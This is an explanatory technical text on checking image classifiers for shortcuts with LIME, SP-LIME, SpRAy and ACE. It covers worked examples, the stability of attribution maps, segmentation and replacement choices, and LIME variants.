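In a small invented example with four documents, every word in an explanation has a coefficient of 1. "Posting" appears in three explanations, so its importance is $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. "Host" appears in two and gets 1.41, and the other words get 1.

| Document | Words in its explanation | Coverage on its own |
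|---|---|---|
| 1 | Posting, Host | 3.15 |
| 2 | Posting, Re | 2.73 |
| 3 | Posting, Host | 3.15 |
| 4 | faith, church | 2.00 |

With a budget of two, picking the documents with the highest individual coverage gives documents 1 and 3. These contain the same words, so together they still cover only 3.15, while documents 1 and 4 together cover 5.15.

Finding the best selection is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. SP-LIME therefore selects greedily, adding at each step the document that raises coverage the most. In the example, it picks document 1 first. It then picks document 4, which adds 2.00 to the coverage, while document 2 would add 1.00 and document 3 would add nothing.

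Greedy selection always reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. This is because coverage is submodular, meaning that a document never adds more to a larger selection than to a smaller one contained in it. Suppose the best $B$ documents cover $c^*$. Adding all of them to the current selection would close the gap to $c^*$, so at least one of them, added alone, must close at least $1/B$ of it, and the greedy choice closes at least as much. After $B$ steps, the remaining gap is at most $(1 - 1/B)^B c^*$, which is less than $c^*/e$.

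However, the guarantee applies only to coverage, and a selection with high coverage can still miss a shortcut. A word that matters in only a few documents has low importance, so a selection with a small budget may well leave it out.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested SP-LIME's selection by asking people without expertise in machine learning, 100 per condition, which of two newsgroup classifiers would work better in the real world. One was the classifier with 94.0% accuracy on held-out posts. For the other, the researchers had first removed many words that don't generalise, and it scored 88.6%. But on web pages about Christianity and atheism from other sources, the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%. Participants saw explanations of at most six documents, with at most six words each. They were good at choosing the better classifier even when the documents were picked at random, and SP-LIME's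 selection improved their choices considerably.

### Why SP-LIME does not carry over to images

The matrix is useful only if each column represents the same feature in every row. This works for text, where a column can stand for a word such as "posting", but superpixel 17 may be snow in one photograph and an ear in the next, so adding up its column gives a meaningless number. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that images need a measure of importance that is comparable across superpixels. They suggest colour histograms as one possibility and leave the problem to future work. Colour alone would probably not be enough here, since it could put snow and white fur in the same column.

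By default, the package uses ridge regression, which gives almost every superpixel a non-zero coefficient. Coverage counts every non-zero coefficient, so a single photograph would count as covering almost everything visible in it, even if the classifier barely uses most of it. To avoid this, a user would have to keep only the few largest coefficients for each image. The method also has to explain every image in the collection before it can select any. At the ten minutes per image that Inception took in 2016, 1,000 photographs would take about a week.

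To get comparable columns, one can group image pieces into concepts, as ACE does, or use named regions. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combines each attribution map with a segmentation of the image into meaningful regions, and records the mean attribution of each region in a table. A user can then compare the attribution of the sky, for example, across many photographs. In the paper's experiments, these tables revealed shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of images, including some that hardly affected accuracy. But the segmentation has to separate the shortcut from its surroundings, which is doubtful for something like a small tag in a corner.

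### The husky and wolf experiment

Selecting the right images helps only if people recognise a shortcut when a map highlights it. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with photographs of huskies and wolves. They chose 20 training images by hand so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and trained a simple linear classifier on the activations of an early layer of Inception. On 60 further images, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

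Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct. In the other two, the classifier had labelled a husky on snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same images with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow, the background or something equivalent as a feature the classifier might be using.

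| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change in the second row is unlikely to be due to chance, because at least 13 students must have started to mention snow and at most two can have stopped.

The design is a bigger problem. No control group answered the questions twice without seeing explanations, so part of the change may have come from a second look at the same ten photographs. The two mistakes were already a strong clue, since 12 students named snow at the start. No group saw explanations of a sound classifier either, so the maps might have reduced trust in that one too. Later studies of planted shortcuts added such controls. The shortcut that Ribeiro and colleagues planted was also large, familiar and perfectly correlated with the training labels. The experiment is therefore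 decent evidence that trained people can recognise an obvious shortcut from LIME maps, but it provides little evidence about subtle ones.

Trust is also a poor measure unless the experimenter knows whether the classifier deserves it. In *Evaluating the performance of the LIME and Grad-CAM explanation methods*, Cian, van Gemert and Lengyel (2020) asked ten people to compare LIME with Grad-CAM, another feature attribution method, on photographs of LEGO bricks. On average, 80% said the Grad-CAM map made them trust the classifier more. But the participants didn't know what the classifier had predicted, so their preference can't show which method is better at revealing a bad prediction.

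### Finding recurring patterns in many maps

In the best-known case of this kind, nobody planted the shortcut. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that computes statistics of small image patches and passes them to a linear model. It tested both on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 classes of object. They performed almost equally well on "horse", with average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks images of the class above the rest) of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

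The network's attribution map highlighted the horse, while the Fisher vector classifier's mostly highlighted the bottom-left corner, where the photograph had a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse images in the collection had such a tag. The corner also stood out when Bach and colleagues averaged the maps of many horse images. Averaging is an easy first check, but it only reveals shortcuts that appear in roughly the same place each time. Snow, for example, would be hard to see in the average if its position varied between photographs.

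Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps into groups instead of averaging them. For one class at a time, the procedure is:

1. Compute an attribution map for every image of the class.
2. Shrink each map to a grid of 20 by 20 cells by adding up the attribution in each cell.
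3. Link each map to the $k$ maps most similar to it, where $k$ is the logarithm of the number of images.
4. Use the links to find out how many groups there are, and assign each map to one.
5. Look at images from each group and work out what the classifier responds to in them.

The fourth step uses some linear algebra. Let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ have a link and 0 otherwise, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of each map's number of links. The matrix $L = D - A$ is called the graph Laplacian. For any vector $v$ that assigns one number to each map,

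$$v^\top L\, v = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,(v_i - v_j)^2$$

This is zero only if linked maps always have the same number. There is one independent way to achieve that for each group with no links to the others, so the number of zero eigenvalues of $L$ equals the number of separate groups. In real data, a few stray links usually join the groups, and the eigenvalues are only close to zero. The user then looks for a few small eigenvalues followed by a jump, called an eigengap. (Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of $L$, which has the same number of zero eigenvalues.)

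For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy found four groups of horse images. In one, the classifier responded to the horse and rider, and in another to hurdles and other features of riding events. The other two contained the copyright tag, one in portrait and the other in landscape photographs, presumably because shrinking both formats to the same square puts the tag in different cells. The network's maps formed a single group. The photographs themselves also formed a single group, so sorting them without the maps would not have exposed the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues edited some images to confirm the finding. The classifier no longer labelled a horse photograph "horse" after they removed the tag, and it labelled a picture of a sports car "horse" after they added one.

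The class "aeroplane" provides better evidence that the grouping itself is useful, because the researchers had already inspected the network's maps for all 20 classes and noticed nothing wrong. The network takes square images, so the preparation step fills the margins by repeating the border pixels. In aeroplane images, these margins are mostly plain blue. SpRAy found a group of images in which the network relied on the margins, and filling them differently strongly affected the network's output.

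SpRAy is less dependable than these two successes suggest. Delzer and Bender used it on nine dataset versions with known shortcuts, to label each image by whether it contained the shortcut. They got no usable labels on four of them, including both versions in which the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was the person's gender. Some of the successes took extensive tuning, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who didn't already know the shortcut could have repeated them. Their test was harder than the horse example, because labelling every image takes more than noticing one suspicious group, and because in most versions the rarest combination of class and shortcut had only eight training images. Even so, finding no suspicious group with SpRAy is only weak evidence that a classifier doesn't rely on a shortcut.

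### What would change with LIME maps

Lapuschkin and colleagues did not use LIME. Their maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the class score and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time. Neuron $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

where $z_{ij}$ is its contribution to neuron $j$ in the next layer and $R_j$ is the amount that neuron $j$ has to pass back. The amounts that reach the pixels add up to the class score.

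Delzer and Bender note that SpRAy can in theory use any attribution method. With LIME, it could analyse a classifier that returns only its outputs, but this would take about 1,000 queries per image, while LRP needs one forward and one backward pass through the network. The user would also have to divide each superpixel's coefficient evenly among its pixels before adding up the values in each cell, because copying the full coefficient to every pixel would give large superpixels too much weight.

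The maps would also be coarser. With 60 superpixels, each covers about seven of the 400 cells on average, so a small tag could easily merge with the grass around it. LIME's random variation would also make the maps differ for reasons unrelated to the classifier.

The aeroplane shortcut would probably not show up in the explanations at all. Like a smooth patch of snow, a plain blue margin hardly changes when LIME fills it with its own mean colour, so its coefficient would be close to zero. Grouping the individual maps cannot recover a pattern that they lack. A user who suspects such a shortcut should repeat the analysis with a different replacement colour.

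### Scoring maps against an object mask

Another way to summarise many maps is to calculate how much of the attribution lies off the object. This takes an object mask, which is a hand-drawn outline of the object (and has nothing to do with LIME's masks of zeros and ones). If $a_p$ is the attribution of pixel $p$, the share of positive attribution outside the outline is

$$s = \frac{\sum_{p \text{ outside}} \max(a_p, 0)}{\sum_{\text{all } p} \max(a_p, 0)}$$

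Suppose LIME gives the husky photograph these coefficients, and all other superpixels get zero.

| Superpixel | Coefficient | Positive part outside the outline |
|---|---|---|
| Snow, left | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Snow, right | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Snow, front | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Head | 0.12 | 0 |
| Paws and snow, half each | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Muzzle | −0.10 | 0 |

The positive coefficients add up to 0.80, of which 0.64 lies outside, so $s = 0.8$.

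How strongly that score counts against the classifier depends on the size of the dog. A map with its attribution spread evenly over the whole image would also score 0.8 if the dog fills only 20% of the photograph, but 0.4 if it fills 60%. Bach and colleagues corrected for size by dividing the average attribution per pixel outside the object by the average inside. For the positive attribution in the example, this ratio is 1 with the small dog and 6 with the large one.

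They used the rectangular boxes that PASCAL VOC supplies instead of drawing their own regions, but these boxes contain some background. A box around an aeroplane taking off at an angle includes a lot of sky, and any attribution to that sky counts as attribution to the aeroplane. Even so, the ratios showed clear differences. The Fisher vector classifier generally relied more on context than the network did, especially for boats and aeroplanes. It used little context for bicycles, cars and motorbikes, probably because a street scene doesn't help to tell them apart.

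An average over the class can hide a shortcut that only some images contain. If a fifth of the horse images contain a tag, and 90% of the attribution lies outside the horse in those images but only 10% in the others, the mean is an unremarkable 26%. It's better to sort the images by the share of attribution outside the horse and look at the highest ones.

### Where the classifier looked and what it used there

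Context can be legitimate evidence, so a high score is not necessarily a fault. Bach and colleagues give rail tracks for "train" and tableware for "dining table" as examples. Water is also reasonable evidence for "boat", but the Fisher vector classifier relied on it too heavily. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that boats blocking the view of the water counted as evidence against "boat", and that the classifier labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

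A low score doesn't show that a classifier relies on the right features either. An attribution map shows which region the classifier used, but the classifier could have used that region's colour, texture, shape or size. Bach and colleagues found that the Fisher vector classifier recognised sheep by the texture of their wool and ignored their exact shape, while the network relied on the outline. Both features lie inside the box, so both classifiers appear to rely on the sheep. LRP's fine-grained maps gave some indication of the difference, because the network's attribution followed the edge of the animal. A LIME map with a few large superpixels could look the same for both.

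In a medical example from Delzer and Bender's experiments, the position of the attribution doesn't show whether the classifier uses the right feature. The task is to classify microscope images of ovarian follicles as primordial or growing. The proper criterion is the number and arrangement of cell layers, but size works as a shortcut because 83% of the primordial follicles in the collection are small and 80% of the growing ones are large. A mask covers the surrounding tissue, so the images show hardly anything except the follicle. Nearly all of the attribution would therefore fall inside the follicle's outline whether the classifier relied on size or on cell layers.

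The network that Delzer and Bender trained on these images classified 84.5% of test cases correctly overall, but only 48.1% for the worst combination of stage and size. They could calculate the second figure because they already suspected size and had labelled the images by it. A more direct test would be to enlarge a small primordial follicle without adding any cell layers and see whether the prediction changes to "growing".

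## Why LIME maps change and when they are wrong

LIME can produce different maps of the same photograph on different runs, and even maps that agree can be wrong. The errors come from the random choice of perturbed samples, the segmentation, the choice of what replaces hidden segments, the kernel width, and a surrogate model that fits the classifier's outputs poorly. Rerunning LIME with the same settings reveals only the effect of the random samples. The other errors recur across runs, so users have to check for them separately.

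### Random sampling

Each run draws new masks, so its coefficients differ slightly from those of the last run. The convergence theorem of Garreau and Mardaoui gives a number of samples $n$ that is certainly enough. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, the coefficients lie within a distance $\varepsilon$ of their limit, with probability at least $1-\eta$, once

$$n \gtrsim \frac{d^7 e^{4/\sigma^2}}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{8d}{\eta}$$

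Here $d$ is the number of superpixels, $\sigma$ is the kernel width, and $\gtrsim$ omits a constant factor. For 60 superpixels, a distance of 0.1 and a probability of 95%, the right-hand side is about $10^{43}$ at the default width, where the exponential is $e^{64}$. The bound would still be too large with a very wide kernel, because $60^7$ alone is 2.8 trillion, so the theorem gives no guarantee at 1,000 samples.

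An ordinary standard error is more useful in practice. For a regression on coin-flip masks with roughly equal weights, it is

$$\text{SE}(\beta_j) \approx \frac{2s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the classifier's outputs around the surrogate model's predictions. Suppose $s$ is 0.18 for the husky. With 1,000 samples, each coefficient has a standard error of about 0.011. A patch of snow with a coefficient of 0.30 is in no danger, but two superpixels with 0.05 and 0.04 will swap places in roughly one run in four. Halving the error takes four times as many samples.

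To measure how much the order changes, a user can repeat the run and compute Kendall's $W$. Suppose $m$ runs each rank the same $k$ superpixels. Let $R_j$ be the sum of the ranks that superpixel $j$ receives, and $\bar R$ the average of these sums. Then

$$W = \frac{12\sum_j (R_j - \bar R)^2}{m^2 (k^3 - k)}$$

$W$ is 1 when every run gives the same order, and it averages $1/m$ when the orders are random. Here is an invented example with three runs.

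| Superpixel | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, left | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Snow, right | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Ear | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Tree | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |

The sums average 7.5, their squared deviations add up to 37, and $W = 444/540 = 0.82$.

Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, ran LIME ten times on each of 100 ImageNet photographs, keeping the superpixels fixed and changing only the masks. They computed $W$ for the ten superpixels with the largest average coefficients, ignoring signs. The mean $W$ was 0.889, which corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.88 between two runs. They also tested LILI and LIME-G, two variants that fill hidden superpixels with generated content, and got means of 0.852 and 0.723. So on ordinary photographs, the order of the main superpixels is fairly stable, but not stable enough to determine which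 superpixel ranks fifth and which sixth.

Tan and colleagues got a much worse result on 100 ImageNet photographs. They compared the top 20 superpixels from ten random seeds, and the Jaccard index between runs was only about 0.4, even with more than 2,000 samples. The kernel probably explains most of the difference. They used the L2 distance with a width of 0.25, which gives almost every sample a negligible weight. LIME became more stable when they removed the weights.

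Fixing the random seed makes a map reproducible but does not remove its sampling error. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, call the result an illusion of stability.

### Segmentation

LIME can give coefficients only to the regions that the segmentation produces. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of segmentation matters on scanned pages. They trained a network on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 documents in 16 categories, and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike. They compared two superpixel algorithms, quickshift and SLIC, with two kinds of regions designed for documents: boxes around text blocks located by text-recognition software, and the cells of a regular grid.

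They scored the maps with two tests, both measured by the area under the curve of the classifier's output. The insertion test restores the regions of a fully hidden page from most to least important (higher is better). The deletion test hides the regions of the original page in the same order (lower is better).

| Regions | Rank correlation between runs | $R^2$ | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
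| Quickshift | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| SLIC | 0.79 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Text boxes only | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

Quickshift, the package's default, gave by far the least stable maps. Part of the reason is that it produces many regions, since stability also fell as the grids became finer.

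Many documents in the collection carry an identification code specific to their class. This code is a known shortcut, and other researchers had already shown that classifiers lose a lot of accuracy when it is obscured. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 documents. With text boxes, LIME ranked the code first in 15 of them. With SLIC, it ranked the code among the top five regions in only five of those 15. In the other ten, the code's average rank was about 39, so a reviewer looking at the usual five highlighted superpixels would have missed it.

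The comparison somewhat favours text boxes, because Telnoff and colleagues started from documents on which the boxes had worked and don't report how often SLIC found a code that the boxes missed. Their explanation, that SLIC dilutes the small code's importance by merging it with the surrounding background, is also doubtful. Hiding a superpixel that contains the whole code removes the code, so that superpixel should receive the code's full effect. SLIC seems at least as likely to have cut some codes into pieces, since a feature's coefficients shrink quickly when it is spread over several superpixels.

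If text boxes are the only regions, LIME can't assign any weight to a stamp, a fold or the edge of the paper.

*Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) is often cited in favour of superpixel algorithms other than quickshift. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues trained a network to recognise malaria in blood cells, marked the parasite by hand in 85 images that it classified correctly, and measured the overlap between the marked area and LIME's top superpixel. The Jaccard index was 0.52 for quickshift with default settings, 0.86 for Felzenszwalb's algorithm, 0.96 for SLIC and 0.98 for Compact-Watershed. But they had tuned the other algorithms to maximise this index, and quickshift rose to 0.89 when they tuned it too. The index also measures agreement with a person's marking, so a faithful map would have scored badly if the network had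 relied on a stain beside the parasite.

Users can also draw the regions themselves. In LIMEcraft (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021), the user outlines an area such as a skin lesion, and the program divides the inside and outside separately so that no superpixel crosses the line. This helps with overlapping objects and noisy images, where automatic segmentation does badly. It helps less with shortcuts that nobody suspects, because the user has to know what to outline.

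Important areas that move when the number of superpixels changes are a sign of a segmentation problem. It helps to draw the superpixel borders over the image before rerunning LIME, because LIME can't separate a hospital tag from a shoulder in the same superpixel, however many samples it uses.

### Replacement

When LIME hides a superpixel, the classifier responds both to the loss of the original pixels and to the colour that replaces them. By default, LIME uses the superpixel's mean colour. This barely changes a patch of snow, so the patch's coefficient can be close to zero even if the classifier depends on snow.

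Sokol and Flach show that covering superpixels with their mean colour can remove little of the information in an image. They used a photograph of a husky in snow, which Inception-v3 labelled "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%, and cut it into 11 superpixels. When they filled every superpixel except the most important one with its own mean colour, the probability fell only to 77%. The snow had become an off-white mosaic, and the borders between patches still followed the edges in the picture. When they used black instead, the probability fell to 9%. They also fitted LIME with each colour. The two leading superpixels had coefficients of 0.409 and 0.326 with mean colour, but 0.299 and 0.332 with black, so their order reversed. Sampling noise can't explain this, because both fits used the same masks.

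Using mean colour makes the coefficient of snow too small, so a map that highlights snow anyway is, if anything, stronger evidence that the snow mattered. Sokol and Flach therefore seem wrong to take their result as a reason to doubt that it mattered in Ribeiro and colleagues' husky demonstration. A map that leaves the snow out is more of a concern, because the classifier may still rely on it.

A contrasting colour such as grey removes more but creates pictures unlike anything in the training data. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, describe a photograph that a classifier labelled "freight car" with a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered the probability to 0.391. Greying out superpixels in the background, with the car still visible, lowered it to 0.003. A map based on such samples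 could wrongly attribute to the background a drop that the grey pattern caused. The classifier's top answer was "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom) for about a fifth of 100,000 grey samples made from 200 photographs.

Filling hidden regions with their mean colour can make LIME miss a background shortcut, and filling them with grey can make it show one that the classifier doesn't use. Trying more colours doesn't always help. Lindl and colleagues tested eight rules for choosing the fill colour on a photograph of a sticking plaster, and none of them made LIME rank the plaster first.

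The main alternative is to fill the hidden superpixels with generated content. Agarwal and Nguyen's LIME-G uses DeepFill, an inpainting network that invents content to match the visible surroundings. Lindl and colleagues' LILI uses a newer network, LaMa, and also hides a few extra pixels around each superpixel. They added this margin because LaMa had rebuilt some rose hips from slivers that the segmentation left at their edges. LILI did rank the plaster first. Its samples also resembled real photographs much more closely than mean-colour samples did, with a Fréchet inception distance (a measure of how much two sets of images differ in a network's activations) of 6.7 against 30.5. Generated content isn't always more realistic, though, as DeepFill's samples scored 56.5, worse than the mean-colour samples.

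Inpainting may miss background shortcuts, though neither paper tests this with a known shortcut. A network that fills gaps to match their surroundings will probably fill a gap in the snow with more snow, so the coefficient is again close to zero, for much the same reason as with mean colour. If LIME hides most of the background and leaves the animal, the network can also paint parts of the animal into the background, as Agarwal and Nguyen saw when DeepFill added feathers and beaks to the backgrounds of bird photographs. Inpainting is better suited to small objects, such as a plaster or a tag, on a plain background.

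The two papers also disagree about stability. Agarwal and Nguyen compared five runs of 500 samples each and found LIME-G more consistent than LIME, while Lindl and colleagues found it less consistent. Both results can be right, because LIME filled hidden superpixels with grey in the first comparison and with mean colour in the second. Grey samples often get a probability near zero regardless of which superpixels are hidden, which leaves little signal to fit. Mean colour avoids that problem and always fills a given superpixel the same way, whereas an inpainting network's fill depends on which other superpixels are hidden.

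Two quick checks can reveal problems with the replacement. First, the user can classify the image with every superpixel replaced. If "wolf" still gets a high probability, the replacement removes too little. Second, the user can list the classifier's top labels for the perturbed samples and look for ones unrelated to the photograph, such as "jigsaw puzzle". The user can then refit with a different replacement and the same masks, as Sokol and Flach did.

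### Kernel width and poor fit

A narrow kernel makes the explanation more local in theory, but it throws away samples. The effective number of samples is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \pi_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \pi_i^2}$$

where $\pi_i$ is the weight of sample $i$. It equals $n$ if all weights are equal and 1 if a single sample has all the weight. For 60 superpixels and 1,000 samples, the package's cosine kernel with a width of 0.25 gives about 950. Narrowing the width to 0.1 cuts this to about 380, yet the weighted average number of hidden superpixels only falls from 29 to 26. With the L2 distance and a width of 0.25, $n_{\text{eff}}$ is close to 1.

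Nobody has a general rule for the right width. In *Green LIME*, Stadler, Müller and Harman (2025) explain that, for tabular data, the width should be small where the classifier's output bends sharply, but the user doesn't know where that is, and what holds around one example may not hold around another. They warn that, with some combinations of width and sample size, LIME can even show a feature raising the prediction in one run and lowering it in the next. For images, testing the width takes little extra computation, because the user can save the masks and outputs and refit with half and double the width without querying the classifier again.

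Even with many samples, a sum of separate effects may describe the classifier badly. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* states that if the surrogate model approximates the classifier poorly, its coefficients cannot count as an explanation.

$R^2$ is the obvious measure of fit, but it is usually computed on the same samples used to fit the surrogate model, which makes the fit look better than it is. A regression with $d$ superpixels and $n$ samples reaches an $R^2$ of about $d/n$ on pure noise. This is only 0.06 for 60 superpixels and 1,000 samples, but 0.4 for 200 superpixels and 500 samples. A similar effect may have occurred in the document study, where $R^2$ rose from 0.24 to 0.29 while the rank correlation between runs fell from 0.76 to 0.62 when Telnoff and colleagues refined the grid around the text boxes from 10 × 10 to 30 × 10. Computing $R^2$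 on a few hundred samples left out of the fit avoids this problem. There is no agreed threshold, but a value near zero means that the surrogate model's fit does not support the map.

### What the LIME variants repair

The survey by Knab and colleagues lists 48 variants of LIME, 20 of which address stability. About half have no public code, and many of the papers compare their variant only with standard LIME, so nobody can say which is best. The table compares six that work on images.

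| Variant | What it changes | What it is meant to fix | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-LIME | number of samples | random variation | many more queries |
| GLIME-Binomial | how it draws masks | samples with negligible weight | hides almost nothing if the width is small |
| DSEG-LIME | segmentation | superpixels that cut through objects | needs a second network, which may miss small features |
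| LILI | replacement | unnatural samples | 2.7 times the running time, and may restore the background |
| SLICE | replacement and choice of superpixels | coefficients with unstable signs | blur leaves much of the content in place |
| LIMEtree | surrogate model | interactions between superpixels | large trees are hard to read |

*S-LIME* (2021) describes the most direct fix, which uses hypothesis tests to decide whether LIME has drawn enough samples for another run to choose the same features. The next four variants change more of the procedure.

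GLIME-Binomial, from Tan and colleagues, builds the kernel into the sampling. Instead of flipping fair coins and then giving most samples a tiny weight, it keeps each superpixel with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

and weights all samples equally. In the limit of many samples, this gives the same coefficients as LIME with the L2 kernel. With $\sigma = 1$, it keeps about 73% of the superpixels, which is a sensible choice. (*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) simply sets the probability to 0.7.) With $\sigma = 0.25$, however, the chance of hiding a given superpixel is about one in nine million. For 60 superpixels and 400 samples, there is a 0.3% chance that even one sample differs from the original photograph. Tan and colleagues report stable explanations from 200 to 400 samples at this width. If their experiment followed the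 formula, the runs agreed because they contained no information.

DSEG-LIME, which three of the survey's authors developed, replaces quickshift with Segment Anything, a large network trained to outline objects. It arranges the segments in a tree, where an animal might be the parent of its head and legs. The user can start with a coarse explanation and divide the important segments further. If the snow becomes a single segment, it keeps its full coefficient instead of losing most of it to fragmentation. A small tag may still be merged into the segment around it.

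SLICE blurs hidden superpixels by an adaptive amount and selects superpixels using the entropy of their coefficients' signs. This entropy is zero if a coefficient always has the same sign and highest if it is positive half the time. Filtering on it is a reasonable way to remove noise. The blur is more worrying for shortcut checks because a blurred feature can still be recognisable, as blurred snow is. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred the birds in 1,000 photographs, a classifier still named 26% of them correctly, compared with 13% with grey and 9% with inpainting.

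LIMEtree replaces the linear formula with a regression tree, which splits the samples by whether a given superpixel is visible. A tree can show that the classifier needs both patches of snow, which a linear formula can't. Sokol and Flach also correct the tree's predictions. For each final branch, they run the classifier on the image that hides the fewest superpixels and store the output. The tree is then exact for those images, but not for the others on the same branch. The tree also can't find a shortcut that covers so many superpixels that the samples rarely hide all of it.

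### A routine for repeated runs

The following routine works with the standard package and some extra code.

1. Segment the image once and save the superpixels. Run LIME ten times with different seeds, and save all the masks and outputs.
2. Compute $W$ for the ten superpixels with the largest average coefficients, along with the standard deviation of each coefficient across the runs. Then fit one surrogate model to all 10,000 samples and use it for the map. Report superpixels as tied if the difference between them is within the remaining error.
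3. Compute $n_{\text{eff}}$, and $R^2$ on samples left out of the fit. Refit with other kernel widths. If the outputs hardly vary, which is the problem that Rashid and colleagues describe, change the segmentation or replacement before adding samples.
4. Repeat with coarser and finer superpixels, and with regions that suit the subject, such as text boxes or organ outlines. The superpixels no longer correspond, so spread each coefficient evenly over its pixels and compare the totals for named areas such as the snow.
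5. Repeat with replacements that fail in different ways, such as mean colour and a contrasting colour, using the same masks. Look at a few dozen of the samples.

Combining three segmentations, three replacements and ten seeds takes 90 LIME runs per image. Lindl and colleagues needed 4.4 seconds per run on a data-centre graphics card, so the full routine would take about seven minutes per image, or longer with inpainting. That is practical for the few dozen images that a reviewer studies closely.

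The report on each image should give the settings, $W$, the held-out $R^2$ and the range of each area's total across settings. Here is an example with invented results for the husky.

| Replacement | $W$ over ten runs | Held-out $R^2$ | Total coefficient of the snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| Grey | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Inpainting | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.03 |

Every row is stable and fits reasonably well, but the rows give very different results for the snow. Accepting the majority result, that the classifier doesn't rely on snow, would be a mistake because mean colour and inpainting may both have left snow in the picture. The grey result doesn't prove that the classifier does rely on snow, since the grey patches themselves could have lowered the "wolf" score. More seeds would only make each of the three results more precise. Finding out requires changing the snow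 itself, for example by putting the same dog on grass, and checking whether the classifier's prediction changes.

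## Running ACE on one class

LIME explains one photograph at a time, whereas ACE takes pieces from many images of one class and groups those that produce similar activations. It returns a ranked list of these groups, called concepts, each with a score for how consistently the classifier responds to it. The main example here is how Inception-v3 recognises the ImageNet class "police van".

Users need images of the class and sets of random images for comparison. The instructions for the published code, *ACE* on GitHub, recommend more than 20 random sets of 50 to 500 images each. To check their own classifier, users also have to write a small wrapper that supplies the network's input size, the class's index, the activations of a chosen layer, and the gradient of the class score with respect to those activations.

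### Cutting up the images

Ghorbani and colleagues took 50 training images of each class and used the SLIC algorithm to cut each image into superpixels three times, into 15, 50 and 80 pieces. That makes 145 pieces per image and 7,250 per class. The coarsest cut is meant to capture whole objects, the middle one parts such as a wheel, and the finest one textures such as asphalt.

Inception-v3 only accepts images of a fixed size, so ACE surrounds each piece with grey (117.5, which counts as zero for this network) and stretches it to that size without keeping its proportions. Stretching lets ACE group a small car window with one twice its size, but it also removes information about size, so ACE would probably miss a shortcut like ovarian follicle size in Delzer and Bender's experiment. *Towards Human Understandable Multi Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) describes a later method that finds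 the pieces with Segment Anything and masks the rest of the input instead of rescaling the pieces.

### Grouping the pieces

ACE runs every stretched piece through the network and records its activations in the mixed_8 layer. The straight-line distance between two sets of activations measures how different the pieces are. Ghorbani and colleagues compared several layers and found that earlier ones were better at matching colours and textures, later ones at matching objects, and mixed_8 was the best compromise.

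The grouping uses k-means with 25 clusters. This algorithm starts with 25 provisional centres, assigns each piece to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its pieces, and repeats until the assignments settle. It is looking for clusters $C_1, \dots, C_{25}$ that make the total squared distance to the centres small:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{25} \sum_{i \in C_j} \lVert a_i - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

Here $a_i$ stands for the activations of piece $i$, and $\mu_j$ is the centre of cluster $j$. The choice of 25 clusters came from trial and error. Another algorithm, affinity propagation, typically produced 30 to 70 clusters, which then needed merging.

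ACE keeps only the 40 pieces nearest each centre, to remove pieces that don't really fit. At most 1,000 of the 7,250 pieces therefore remain. It also drops whole clusters that are too rare. With 50 images, a cluster has to meet at least one of these conditions:

- Its pieces come from more than 25 images.
- Its pieces come from at least 13 images, and there are more than 50 of them.
- It has more than 100 pieces, whatever their source.

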